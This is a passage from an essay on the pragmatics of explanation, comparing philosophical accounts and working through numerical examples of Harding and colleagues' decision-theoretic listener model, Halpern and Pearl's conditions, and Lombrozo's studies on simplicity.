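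Harding and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the suntan example. Alice comes back tanned from a work trip, and when Bob asks why, she says that she was in Rome. Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, her answer is worse. It may also be a poor answer if he already knew where she had been, because hearing it would not make him expect her tan any more than he did before. Gärdenfors's account therefore implies something like a novelty requirement without adding one as a separate condition.

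But information can lower surprise without explaining anything. In an example from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not whether men can become pregnant, will be less surprised by the outcome after learning that the man took them. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Páez, in *Artificial explanations*, objects more generally that Gärdenfors's analysis fits neither how philosophers have understood explanation nor how scientists explain.

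The common reply is again to restrict explanations to causal dependence. On the but-for test, the pills are not a cause, so they cannot explain why the man does not become pregnant. This reply is harder to defend with the repaired tests that cover overdetermination. Suppose a model has one variable for whether the man can become pregnant and another for whether he takes the pills. Either his inability or the pills would be enough to prevent pregnancy, just as either match was enough to burn the forest. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 test lets us change the first variable, and the pills then make a difference, so they count as a cause. Treating the man's inability as exogenous avoids this result, because the test does not let us change exogenous variables. The causal restriction is still the right kind of reply, but it depends on a good choice of model.

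### Explaining as a conversational act

Peter Achinstein (1984) argues in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* that van Fraassen's theory depends too little on the audience to be genuinely pragmatic. He defends an "illocutionary" theory, which treats explaining as something a person does in speaking, like promising or warning. On his theory, whether an explanation is good depends on both the person explaining and the audience. Van Fraassen's theory depends less on the people involved, because once context has supplied P, X and R, a proposition is either relevant to the question or not.

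If explaining is a conversational act, the general rules of conversation should apply to it. The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that people in conversation assume a cooperative principle. As *Grice’s Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims* describes it, each person should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the exchange requires but no more.

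The psychologist Denis Hilton applies these maxims in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), which holds that a causal explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. His model also includes contrasts, as when someone asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 and not on North Korea in 1951. A suitable answer is that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

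A speaker who follows Grice's maxims will usually leave out superfluous causes and facts that the listener already knows, so in ordinary cases minimality and novelty follow from being cooperative. Hilton's model differs from Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition when a speaker says too much. If either arsonist's match was enough to start the fire, "both arsonists did it" is not an explanation on Halpern and Pearl's definition, but on Hilton's model it may be an explanation that is too long. It need not be too long if the listener wants to know whom to arrest.

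### Strevens against Potochnik

Michael Strevens would say that all these writers are describing how people communicate explanations, not what explanations are. In his view, a set of causal facts explains an event, and when we give an explanation we are trying to convey some of those facts. This view has much to support it. If salt stops dissolving in a beaker of water because the solution is saturated, saturation is the reason whether or not anyone wonders about it. Chemists can look for the explanation before they know whom they will tell. If they get it wrong, they can correct the mistake by taking more measurements, not by satisfying their audience.

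Strevens can also account for some of the selection that others attribute to the listener. He requires an explanation to cite only details that made a difference to what it explains. The arsonist's sneeze made no difference to the fire, so the explanation should omit it whoever is listening. To account for the rest, he can draw on David Lewis's view that an event has one whole explanation, the complete truth about its causal history, and that the explanations people give are parts of it. Hanson's four speakers would then each give part of the same whole explanation.

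Van Fraassen replies that a being who knew everything but had no particular interests would never ask why anything happened. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but in his view that information is not itself an explanation. This need not undermine Strevens's view, because the causal facts would be the same whether or not the being asked about them.

Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, offers a stronger challenge, because she concedes that explanations must describe real dependence and that our interests do not change the facts. She still argues for "putting communication first", because she thinks an audience's interests help determine which facts explain. For example, vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that have not. Biologists may ask why the bats share food selectively instead of not sharing at all. One explanation is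 that sharing benefits a bat in the long run, because a hungry bat risks starving and the bats it has fed will feed it in turn. Another would describe how the trait passes from one generation to the next, through genes or through learning. Both have the same explanandum and contrast, but a biologist interested in natural selection wants the first explanation and one interested in inheritance wants the second.

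Lewis would count both as parts of the whole explanation. Potochnik thinks that combining them would make the explanation worse for either biologist, not just longer. Including details of inheritance in an explanation of why sharing pays would falsely imply that the benefit of sharing depends on those details. She concludes that the combined explanation would get the explanatory facts themselves wrong.

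Potochnik also predicts that scientists with different interests will keep producing separate explanations of the same phenomenon, and will combine them only when someone wants to know how the factors interact. She thinks the history of science shows this pattern and that Strevens's approach gives no reason to expect it. But the prediction hardly separates the two views, because researchers would produce the same variety if they simply conveyed the parts of Lewis's whole explanation that interested them.

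Potochnik's claim about the combined explanation is a better test. One could give that explanation to biologists interested in natural selection, plus a sentence saying that the benefit of sharing does not depend on how bats inherit the trait. If they find it accurate but too long, the original fault lay in what the extra details implied, and Strevens is right to treat it as a fault of presentation. If they still think it misidentifies what the sharing depended on, that would support Potochnik. The first result seems more likely, since Potochnik herself describes the problem as what citing a fact "signals", and a speaker can usually correct a misleading signal by adding a sentence.

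Strevens therefore has the better case about what the explanatory facts are. But a biologist cannot use his requirement that a detail make a difference to decide which explanation of the bats to give, because both the benefit of sharing and the inheritance of the trait made a difference. To choose between them, the biologist needs some account of what the listener wants to know. Harding and colleagues agree with Potochnik that such an account should come first, but they complain that earlier proposals, including hers, are largely informal.

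## How can an explanation's value to a listener be calculated?

Harding and colleagues replace these informal proposals with a calculation. They assume that someone who asks why something happened has a choice to make, and they score an explanation by the reward he obtains after hearing it minus the reward he would have obtained without it. They call this gain Goodness, but it is unrelated to the goodness of a partial explanation in Halpern and Pearl. Harding and colleagues circulated the account as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2026. There seem to be no published replies yet.

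### Rational speech act models

The calculation builds on rational speech act models, which linguists and psychologists use to express Grice's ideas about conversation mathematically. Suppose Alice tells Bob that some of the guests have left. This would still be true if all of them had left, but Bob will usually conclude that some remain, because otherwise she would have said "all". The models reproduce this inference in three steps. A literal listener believes only what the words literally mean. A speaker predicts how the literal listener would react to each thing she could say, and chooses her words accordingly. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker probably knows from her choice of words.

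In most of these models, the speaker only wants to inform the listener. Harding and colleagues, following Sumers and others, assume that the speaker wants to help the listener get what he wants. They represent the listener's aims as a decision problem, which consists of the actions open to him and a reward r(a, s) for taking action a in situation s.

### What "because" tells a literal listener

In this account, "because X" is true in a situation if X is an actual cause of the explanandum there. This makes "because X" more informative than X alone. Take Alice's tan again, and suppose Bob knows that either a sunny trip to Rome or a visit to a tanning salon would have been enough to cause it. That leaves him five possibilities:

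- she went only to the salon, and it was cloudy in Rome;
- she went only to the salon, and it was sunny in Rome;
- she went to Rome and the salon, and it was cloudy in Rome;
- she went to Rome and the salon, and it was sunny in Rome;
- she went only to Rome, and it was sunny there.

"I was in Rome" is true in the last three. "I'm tanned because I was in Rome" is true only in the last two, since a cloudy trip did not cause the tan. Bob therefore learns that it was sunny, although Alice did not mention the weather.

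After hearing a message m, the literal listener discards the situations in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1:

P₀(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) if m is true in s, and 0 otherwise,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". He then chooses an action a with probability

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β · Σₛ P₀(s | m) · r(a, s)).

The sum is the reward he expects from a. The number β measures how rational he is. If β is 0, he picks an action at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always picking the one with the highest expected reward.

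### Bob's roof in numbers

Suppose Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, and he thinks his four equations for the neighbour's fire are equally likely: F = R (only the roof matters), F = D (only the drought matters), F = min(R, D) (both are necessary) and F = max(R, D) (either is enough). Replacing his roof has a reward of 0 under all four. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if only the drought matters and −1 otherwise. In fact both causes were necessary, so he ought to replace it.

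If Alice says "because of the thatch", Bob rules out F = D. Keeping the roof has a reward of −1 under each of the other three equations, so its expected reward is −1. With β = 1, he replaces the roof with probability

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368 ≈ 0.73.

If she says "because of the drought", he rules out F = R instead. Keeping the roof then has an expected reward of (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3, and the probability that he replaces it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.58. If she says nothing, keeping the roof has an expected reward of (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −1/2, and the probability that he replaces it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.62.

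Since both causes were necessary, Bob actually gets 0 if he replaces the roof and −1 if he keeps it. The results for the literal listener are:

| Alice's answer | Probability that Bob replaces his roof | His average reward | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of the thatch" | 0.73 | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought" | 0.58 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Silence | 0.62 | −0.38 | 0 |

The answer "Because of the drought" is true, but it leaves Bob worse off than no answer would. It eliminates an equation under which he should replace his roof, which raises the probability of F = D, the only equation under which he should keep it, from 1/4 to 1/3. Each answer eliminates one false equation and raises the probability of the true equation to 1/3, so the answers are equally informative about how the fire started. But they are not equally useful to Bob, because his rewards depend on whether the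 thatch was a cause, not on whether the drought was.

The figures also depend on Bob sometimes making mistakes. Harding and colleagues say that they mostly set β to infinity, so that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward. With that setting, a literal Bob would replace his roof after either answer and after silence, because keeping it has a negative expected reward in all three cases, so both answers would have a gain of 0. The thatch answer is more useful for any finite β above 0, as Harding and colleagues say, but with these payoffs its advantage disappears as β approaches infinity.

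With other payoffs, a true answer can leave even a perfectly rational listener worse off. Suppose that keeping the roof is worth 2.5 instead of 1 if only the drought matters. The expected reward of keeping it is then −1/8 after silence and +1/6 after "because of the drought". This answer therefore leads Bob to keep a roof he would otherwise have replaced, and his gain is −1.

Harding and colleagues argue that Alice's answer is not just advice, because it can support opposite actions. In one version of the example, she doesn't know whether Bob wants to protect his house or hopes it will burn down so that he can claim the insurance. They weight each possible decision problem by its probability and add up the rewards. "Because of the thatch" is still the better answer, since it helps Bob decide to replace his roof in the first case and to keep it in the second.

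They use decision problems in the same way to interpret Hanson's example of a road death. A physician normally cites the haemorrhage because we imagine her writing an autopsy report. If she had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would be useless, whatever her profession. This approach improves on van Fraassen's three tests, which he did not say how to combine, because it expresses the listener's gain as a single number.

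### The speaker and the pragmatic listener

The reward the speaker can expect the literal listener to get from message m in situation s is

U(m, s) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) · r(a, s).

These are the average rewards in the table, −0.27 for the thatch and −0.42 for the drought. The speaker chooses m with probability

P_S(m | s) ∝ exp(β_S · [U(m, s) − Cost(m)]),

where β_S measures how rational she is. The cost includes the effort of producing the message and the effort of understanding it. If "because of the thatch and the drought" is also available, it leaves only the true equation, but Bob still replaces his roof with probability 0.73. Any extra cost therefore makes Alice prefer to mention the thatch alone. Cost need not depend on length. "The most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" usually takes more effort to understand than "the short circuit caused the fire", but not for someone who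 knows which event people are calling the most noteworthy and has never heard the term "short circuit".

The pragmatic listener updates on the speaker's choice of words:

P_L(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) · P_S(m | s).

He chooses an action in the same way as the literal listener, but with P_L in place of P₀. If π_L(a | m) is the probability that he chooses a, and π_Prior(a) is the probability that he would have chosen it without an explanation, then his gain is

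Gain(m, s) = Σₐ π_L(a | m) · r(a, s) − Σₐ π_Prior(a) · r(a, s).

This formula does not subtract a penalty for length. Such a penalty affects what the speaker says, and so what the listener can infer, but it does not directly lower an explanation's value.

The final score can differ a good deal from the literal listener's. Suppose Alice always chooses the more useful of the two single-cause answers, which have the same cost, and Bob still has β = 1. She then mentions the drought only if F = D. A pragmatic Bob assumes that she chose this way, so when he hears "because of the drought", he concludes that the roof did not matter and replaces his own with probability 0.27. His gain is −0.35, compared with −0.04 for the literal listener. After "because of the thatch", the probability is 0.73 and the gain is +0.11, as before.

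The equations also fail to require the speaker to tell the truth. In the usual rational speech act model, the speaker's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true situation. A false message makes this probability 0 and the logarithm minus infinity, so she never uses one. Replacing the logarithm with the listener's reward removes this safeguard. Bob's rewards are the same under F = R and F = min(R, D), so Alice blames the drought equally often in both cases (46% of the time with β_S = 1), even though the drought is not a cause under F = R.

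A pragmatic Bob who allows for this learns less than a literal Bob. After hearing "because of the thatch", he still thinks there is a 22% chance that only the drought mattered, and he replaces his roof with probability 0.63, barely more than if the speaker had said nothing. Restricting the speaker to true messages brings the probability that he replaces his roof back to 0.73. Harding and colleagues probably intend a restriction like this, since they want "because" to communicate causal information, and the theory needs it unless the speaker always chooses the best message.

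### When the speaker does not know the listener's aims

Harding and colleagues accept that most people who ask why something happened do not have a particular decision in view that the speaker could identify. If they did, they could simply ask what to do. For these cases, they propose a standard decision problem called the manipulation game. The listener picks one endogenous variable X, other than those in the explanandum φ, and scores points for the contexts in which changing X would change whether φ is true. If M is the actual causal model, his reward is

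r(X, M) = Σᵤ P(u) · Manipulates(X, φ | M, u),

where P(u) is the probability of context u. Manipulates is 1 if some intervention on X would make φ false when it is true, or true when it is false, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all contexts, including those in which φ did not happen, so the reward does not depend on which context is actual.

Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs, there is a drought 80% of the time, and the two are independent. If both are necessary for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so citing the roof scores 0.8. The drought makes a difference only if the roof is thatched, so citing the drought scores 0.1. If either is enough for a fire, the roof scores 0.2 because it matters only when there is no drought, and the drought scores 0.9 because it matters only when the roof is not thatched. The model predicts that a speaker will cite the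 rarer cause when both are necessary and the more common one when either is enough.

The game also suggests why "because there was oxygen in the air" is a poor answer. If a fire needs thatch, drought and oxygen, and oxygen is always present, removing it makes a difference only when the other two are present. So picking oxygen scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, less than either alternative, and someone who wanted to control fires would do badly by concentrating on it.

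Harding and colleagues note that when all variables have two values, the reward matches a causal version of ΔP, a psychological measure of causal strength. ΔP is the probability of the effect with the cause present minus its probability with the cause absent. The reward and ΔP agree in the fire example, but if a variable promotes an effect in some contexts and prevents it in others, these opposite effects partly cancel in ΔP, while both count toward the reward in the manipulation game.

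One weakness of using the game as a substitute for people's real aims is that it treats every variable as equally easy to change, although Bob can replace a roof and cannot end a drought. One could remove variables that nobody can change from the list of options, but then the drought could never be the best choice, even for someone who wants to know when to be careful with matches. When people's aims are unknown, the choice of game determines which explanations score well.

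### How much detail to give

A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, and Bob asks why. "Because the target is scarlet" and "because the target is red" are both true, but most people prefer the second. Philosophers say the second cause is more proportional to its effect. Harding and colleagues adapt this example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show that their model can produce the preference without a separate rule about detail.

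In their version, targets can be scarlet, crimson or blue. Bob knows that the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not whether it pecks at crimson or blue, so there are four possibilities. He wants to buy targets for a demonstration, and gets a reward of 1 if he buys exactly the colours the pigeon pecks at and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four possibilities are equally likely, messages carry no penalty, and everyone chooses as well as possible, picking at random between equally good options. Without an explanation, Bob chooses correctly a quarter of the time.

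Alice can say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, red, scarlet or blue, or coloured. A literal listener who hears "scarlet" learns nothing, because scarlet is a cause in all four cases. The paper leaves one of the four out of its interpretation of this message, apparently by mistake, but the result is the same. If he hears "red", he learns that the pigeon pecks at crimson too, and has an even chance of being right about blue. If he hears "coloured", he will buy all three. A speaker who knows that the pigeon pecks only at scarlet and crimson will therefore say "red".

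If Alice says "red", the pragmatic listener infers that the pigeon does not peck at blue, because she would otherwise have said "coloured". He buys the right targets, and his gain is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If she says "scarlet", he infers that the pigeon pecks at nothing else, because she would have used a broader term if one applied. He then buys the wrong targets, and his gain is −1/4. If Alice avoids saying "scarlet or blue" because it is awkward, he can no longer infer from "scarlet" whether the pigeon also pecks at blue.

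The preference for "red" depends on what Bob can do with the answer. If crimson targets were not for sale, "scarlet" and "red" would be equally useful to him. Someone who thinks proportionality makes an explanation better regardless of the listener will see this as a defect. Harding and colleagues accept the consequence, and say that the best explanation may lack some of the usual virtues when the listener has unusual beliefs or aims.

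### Which of Halpern and Pearl's conditions survive?

Harding and colleagues keep only one of the four conditions in the 2005 definition, EX1, which requires the asker to know that the explanandum happened. They reject minimality (EX3) partly because someone who wants to confront everyone who stole his milk needs to hear about both thieves, even if either alone could have emptied the carton. They reject the novelty requirement in EX4 partly because telling someone who knows he is late that his friend is cross about it can reassure him that nothing else is wrong.

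Harding and colleagues object that EX2 excludes good explanations when the listener doesn't know how things work. Suppose only the roof mattered in the neighbour's fire. "Because of the thatch" then seems the only good answer. But Bob also considers F = D possible, and under that equation the thatch is not a cause, so the answer fails EX2. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that Alice would have to cite the thatch and the drought together to satisfy EX2, even though the drought had nothing to do with the fire.

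This criticism of the basic definition is fair, but Bob needs the general definition because he does not know the causal model. Under the general definition, an explanation can include a causal statement ψ. Let ψ be "for at least one setting of the drought, changing the roof changes whether the house burns". This is true under F = R, F = min(R, D) and F = max(R, D), and false under F = D. The thatch is a cause under all three equations that satisfy ψ, so "ψ, and the roof was thatched" satisfies EX2. It also satisfies EX3, because any less restrictive statement would also allow F = D.

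In the listener model, hearing "because of the thatch" leaves Bob with exactly the three equations that satisfy ψ, so he learns the same thing under both theories. Halpern and Pearl state the causal information separately, whereas Harding and colleagues include it in the meaning of "because".

The earlier version of the paper objects that, under the general definition, the causal statement need not be related to the explanandum. EX3 largely answers this objection by ruling out superfluous causal information. An unrelated statement could replace ψ only if it happened to be true in exactly the same three of Bob's four models. The earlier version also rightly objects that the facts cited must still be new to the listener, which is why even the general definition gives Bob no explanation. The roof example is a good argument against EX4 as written, but not against EX2 in its general form.

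Harding and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, asking why the quality of an explanation in the actual situation should depend on what else the listener considers possible. Halpern and Pearl's reason was that the asker should be able to see that the answer, if true, would be a cause or very likely to be one. Whether this requires EX2 depends on where the answer comes from. Bob can rely on Alice's word that the thatch was a cause. A fire investigator who discovers on her own that the roof was thatched must judge from what she already knows whether the thatch caused the fire, and EX2 describes when she can be certain that it did.

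### What the model takes for granted

Harding and colleagues assume that Alice knows the actual situation and wants only to help Bob, so he can rely on what she tells him. Suppose Bob's neighbour's house burned and the person blaming the thatch sells slate roofs. Bob should give that explanation less weight, but the model's pragmatic listener cannot. Harding and colleagues say that future versions of the model could drop both assumptions.

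The speaker must also know the listener's probabilities and either his payoffs or how likely each set of payoffs is, and small errors can matter. For a perfectly rational literal Bob, the drought answer was harmless when keeping his roof was worth 1 under F = D, but lowered his payoff by 1 when it was worth 2.5. If Alice got that number wrong, she could harm him with a true explanation while trying to help. Bob cannot check the score himself, because calculating it requires knowing which situation is actual.

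The theory also assumes that every causal model the listener considers contains the same variables. This excludes listeners who have never heard of the cause. The theory can represent a case where Mr Johansson's acquaintance doesn't know that asbestos causes cancer. But if the acquaintance has never heard of asbestos, his models contain no variable for it, and the theory doesn't cover the explanation he most needs. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a new variable.

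The roof example also assumes that whatever caused the neighbour's fire would have the same effect on Bob's house. Otherwise, learning about the neighbour's roof would not help Bob decide about his own. The assumption is unnecessary when the decision is about the past event itself, such as whom to blame for it.

Although Harding and colleagues say virtually any account of actual cause will do, the numbers depend on which one we use. A code implementation of their model uses a but-for test, so neither the thatch nor the drought counts as a cause if either alone was enough. "Because of the drought" then leaves only F = D and F = min(R, D) as possibilities, and the literal Bob replaces his roof with probability 0.50 instead of 0.58. The thatch answer is still better, but the drought answer does more harm than before.

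Scientific explanation raises a different problem because scientists often ask why something happens without having a decision to make. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter conference version of the account, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard say that extending the account to such cases will require further philosophical work. The longer paper suggests treating a scientific community as the listener. It also proposes that a scientist who seeks an explanation on their own is trying to prepare an answer to a why-question from an imagined listener with similar aims.

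This gives them a reply to Strevens, who holds that chemists can discover why salt stops dissolving before they have anyone to tell. On their view, the chemists are acquiring the ability to tell someone. But to acquire that ability, the chemists need an accurate causal model of the solution, and imagining a listener does not help them find one. The imagined listener matters only when the chemists decide which parts of the model to report.

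## Should an explanation contain only what is needed?

Someone who knows what caused an event still has to decide how many of the causes to mention. The usual advice is to mention no more than necessary, but this can mean three things. An explanation may have no removable part, it may have fewer parts than any other, or it may take the least effort to say and understand. Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition, EX3, requires only that no part be removable.

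In the forest fire where lightning alone was enough but the two matches worked only together, the asker might consider every combination that would have burned the forest. We can start with "lightning struck and both arsonists dropped matches" and remove whatever the causal condition allows. If we remove the lightning first, we are left with "both arsonists dropped matches". We cannot shorten this to one match, because if only one arsonist dropped a match and lightning started the fire, that match was not a cause. If we remove the matches first, we are left with "lightning struck". Neither answer can be shortened, even though the first has two parts and the second has one.

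Halpern and Pearl have a good reason not to require that an explanation have the fewest possible parts. On their definition, "lightning struck" can be an explanation for this asker even if there was no lightning. If they required the fewest parts, this one-part explanation would rule out the two-part "both arsonists did it" on a night without a storm, only because lightning was possible.

The effort an explanation takes depends on its wording and the listener as well as on the number of causes, so Harding and colleagues assign each message its own effort value instead of counting its parts.

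### Keeping out irrelevant facts

The best argument for a strict requirement comes from what happens without one. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper they first presented in 1997, examine Gärdenfors's definition. As they state it, X explains E if the asker does not already know X and

Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E),

where Pr⁻ gives the probabilities the asker would have if he did not know E. The burning of a house cannot explain itself under this definition, because the asker knows that the house burned. But "the house burned and this coin landed heads" does explain it. The asker doesn't know how the coin landed, so he doesn't know the whole statement. And since the statement includes the fire, it raises the probability of the fire to 1, which gives it the highest possible explanatory power. Chajewska and Halpern point out that practically any other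 fact would do as well as the coin.

A real explanation can also include irrelevant facts. Suppose David has the flu because he played with Sara, who had it. If playing with Sara raises the probability of flu from 2% to 30%, then playing with Sara and the coin landing heads also raise it to 30%, so the two explanations are equally good under Gärdenfors's definition. Chajewska and Halpern consider limiting which facts an explanation may contain, for instance to diseases when someone asks about symptoms. They object that we would then have to justify the limits, and that we could still add an irrelevant disease.

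Halpern and Pearl's definition needs two conditions to exclude the coin. They count every event as a trivial cause of itself, so "the house burned" satisfies the causal condition without the coin. EX3, the minimality condition, therefore removes the coin. EX4, the novelty condition, then rejects "the house burned" because the asker already knows it. Without minimality, anyone could get around the novelty requirement by adding a coin toss to a known fact. A theory with a strict novelty requirement thus needs some strict rule against additions.

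Instead of EX3, we could require every fact in an explanation to be a cause. This would exclude the coin and the arsonist's sneeze, but allow a second cause even if the event would have happened without it. Harding and colleagues get this result from the meaning of "because", provided that "because X and Y" means that X and Y were each causes. They need this reading because an actual cause is always a single fact under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, so a pair would never qualify. And if sufficient causes were enough, the sneeze would qualify too.

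The weaker rule has a drawback when nobody knows which candidate was the cause. In the broken bottle case, "Suzy and Billy both threw" is a reasonable explanation for someone who doesn't know whose rock arrived first, although only one throw was a cause. For a speaker who knows what happened, the weaker rule is enough to keep out irrelevant facts, so the argument from irrelevance gives her no reason to omit a real cause just because another would have been enough.

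### Two milk thieves

Harding and colleagues argue against EX3 with an example of this kind. Bob comes home to find his milk gone. He knows that at least one of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank it, and that either could have done so alone. He asks Alice, a third roommate, why the milk is gone. In fact, Charlie and Dana both drank it.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, "Charlie and Dana both did" is not an explanation, because "Charlie did" already satisfies the causal condition. But Bob wants to confront whoever took the milk, and Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

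| Bob confronts | Only Charlie drank it | Only Dana drank it | Both drank it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Bob thinks the three possibilities equally likely and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, choosing at random to break ties. If Alice says "both did", he confronts both and gets a reward of 1. If she says "Charlie did" and Bob takes her literally, he still thinks it equally likely that Charlie acted alone and that both did it. The expected reward is then (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 for confronting Charlie and (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 for confronting both. He picks one at random and, since both are guilty, gets 0.5 on average.

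The longer answer is therefore worth 0.5 more to the literal listener, and Alice will prefer the shorter one only if it saves her effort worth more than 0.5. Harding and colleagues use this difference to measure redundancy. The more useful a message is than the best alternative, the less redundant it is, and the more extra effort it justifies. By this measure, mentioning the drought as well as the thatch was completely redundant in the case of Bob's roof.

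Redundancy also depends on what Bob expects. Suppose he knows that Dana takes his milk on 80% of days and Charlie on 20%, independently of each other. If Alice says "Charlie did", Bob now thinks it 80% likely that Dana did too, so he confronts both and gets 1. The longer answer then adds nothing useful. "Dana did" is much worse, because Bob would think it 80% likely that she acted alone, and would let Charlie off. Both short answers satisfy Halpern and Pearl's definition, which does not distinguish between them.

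A defender of EX3 could reply that Alice can give Bob two explanations, "Charlie did" and "Dana did", since each is acceptable separately. This makes the requirement less restrictive than it looks, but it gives Alice no reason to continue after the first name, and a program designed to produce one explanation would stop there. A defender could also reply that Bob is really asking who drank the milk, not why it is gone. That may be so, but we know it only because we know what he plans to do with the answer, and Harding and colleagues want a theory of explanation to include that kind of information.

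### Why the best answer earns nothing

The same example shows a problem with Harding and colleagues' own measure. Before Alice says anything, confronting Charlie alone has an expected reward of (1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0, and so does confronting Dana alone. Confronting both has an expected reward of (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/3. Bob would therefore have confronted both without the explanation. He gets 1 either way, so the listener's gain from "both did" is 0.

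"Charlie did" has a lower gain, as Harding and colleagues claim. If both answers take equal effort to say, a pragmatic Bob knows that Alice would have named both roommates if both were guilty. He concludes that Dana is innocent and confronts only Charlie, so his payoff is 0 instead of 1 and the gain is −1. The measure ranks the answers correctly, but it gives the better one the same score as saying nothing.

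It does so because it compares Bob's rewards only in the actual situation. If Charlie had acted alone, "Charlie did" would have had a gain of 1, because it would have stopped Bob from also confronting Dana. Averaged over the three possibilities, Alice's answers have a gain of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3, so Bob has a good reason to ask. When both are guilty, the answer raises his confidence that he should confront both from one third to certainty. The gain does not reflect this, because an explanation can increase it only by changing what the listener does, not by giving him a better reason to do it.

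Harding and colleagues call the exact payoffs arbitrary, since they only want to show which answer is better. But the payoffs determine whether the better answer has any value. If confronting both when one is innocent had a reward of −1 instead of 0, Bob would have started by confronting just one, and "both did" would have had a gain of 1.

The cost threshold of 0.5 also applies only to a literal listener. If the longer answer's extra cost is high enough, Alice names one roommate at random whenever both are guilty. A pragmatic Bob who hears "Charlie did" then thinks it two-thirds likely that Charlie acted alone, so he confronts only Charlie and gets 0 if both are guilty. Alice expected the shorter answer to reduce his payoff by 0.5, but it reduces it by 1.

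### Details the listener can work out

Halpern and Pearl's conditions make the explanation too short in the milk example, but they can make it too long in the case of Victoria's tan. Their complete explanation has to include the sunny weather as well as her holiday. EX3 does not remove the weather, because the holiday alone fails the causal condition.

Most people would not mention the sun. In Harding and colleagues' version, Bob can already infer from "because I was in Rome" that it was sunny there. Adding "and it was sunny" gives him no new information, so any extra effort it takes counts against the longer answer. Harding and colleagues add that the longer answer would be better if working out the weather were hard enough, as it might be for a young child.

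But some people still need to know about the sun. A friend who finds Victoria's boarding pass learns that she went to the Canary Islands, but not that the trip caused her tan. Like the fire investigator who discovers the thatch, he has nobody telling him the cause, so he still needs to find out about the weather.

### Do people prefer simpler explanations?

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked 48 students to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet. Some read about an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease.

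The students could also have chosen the two diseases that caused one symptom each. That answer has no removable part, but it has one more cause than necessary. Other options combined the disease that caused both symptoms with one of the others, so they had a removable part. Hardly anyone chose either kind of answer.

The students may have chosen the single disease because it seemed more likely, so the result does not show that people value simplicity for itself. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, only one in a hundred has both of the other two diseases. When Lombrozo asked the students for their reasons, 39% of those who chose the single disease said that it was more probable, another 39% said that it was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity. The remaining students had to choose between two single diseases, and 92% chose the more common one.

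Lombrozo's later experiments gave participants the frequency of each disease. They still leaned towards the single disease until the frequencies made the pair about four times as likely. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its disease was. The preference disappeared when the information made it certain that the pair was more probable. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they have no clear information about it. This supports simplicity as a rule of thumb, but not as a requirement for every explanation.

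### Which causes do people count?

In Lombrozo's first experiment, the answer with the fewest causes also had the fewest unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separate these two measures. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. In one explanation, the insomnia and poor appetite arose independently, so there are two causes and both are unexplained. In another, depression caused them both, so there are three causes but only the depression is unexplained.

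Pacer and Lombrozo recruited 68 people online for their first experiment and analysed the answers of the 36 who passed reading checks. In one condition, the causes had the same structure as Billy's: two alien diseases together produced the symptoms, and a third could cause both of those diseases. In the other condition, the diseases formed a chain in which one could cause another, which produced the symptoms. Naming both diseases in the chain adds a cause but leaves the number of unexplained causes at one. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number of causes.

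EX3 excludes the third disease because the two that directly produce the symptoms already satisfy the causal condition, but people prefer the answer that includes it. Halpern and Pearl could reply that participants already knew about the first two diseases, since nothing else produced these symptoms, and that only the third was new to them. But the same reasoning would favour the longer answer in the chain case, where counting unexplained causes predicts no preference.

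Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that explanations with few unexplained causes help people predict and intervene, as when treating Billy's depression would relieve both of his other problems. They also found that people preferred such explanations more strongly when the root cause was more closely linked to its effects. This fits Harding and colleagues' view that an explanation is good if it helps the listener act.

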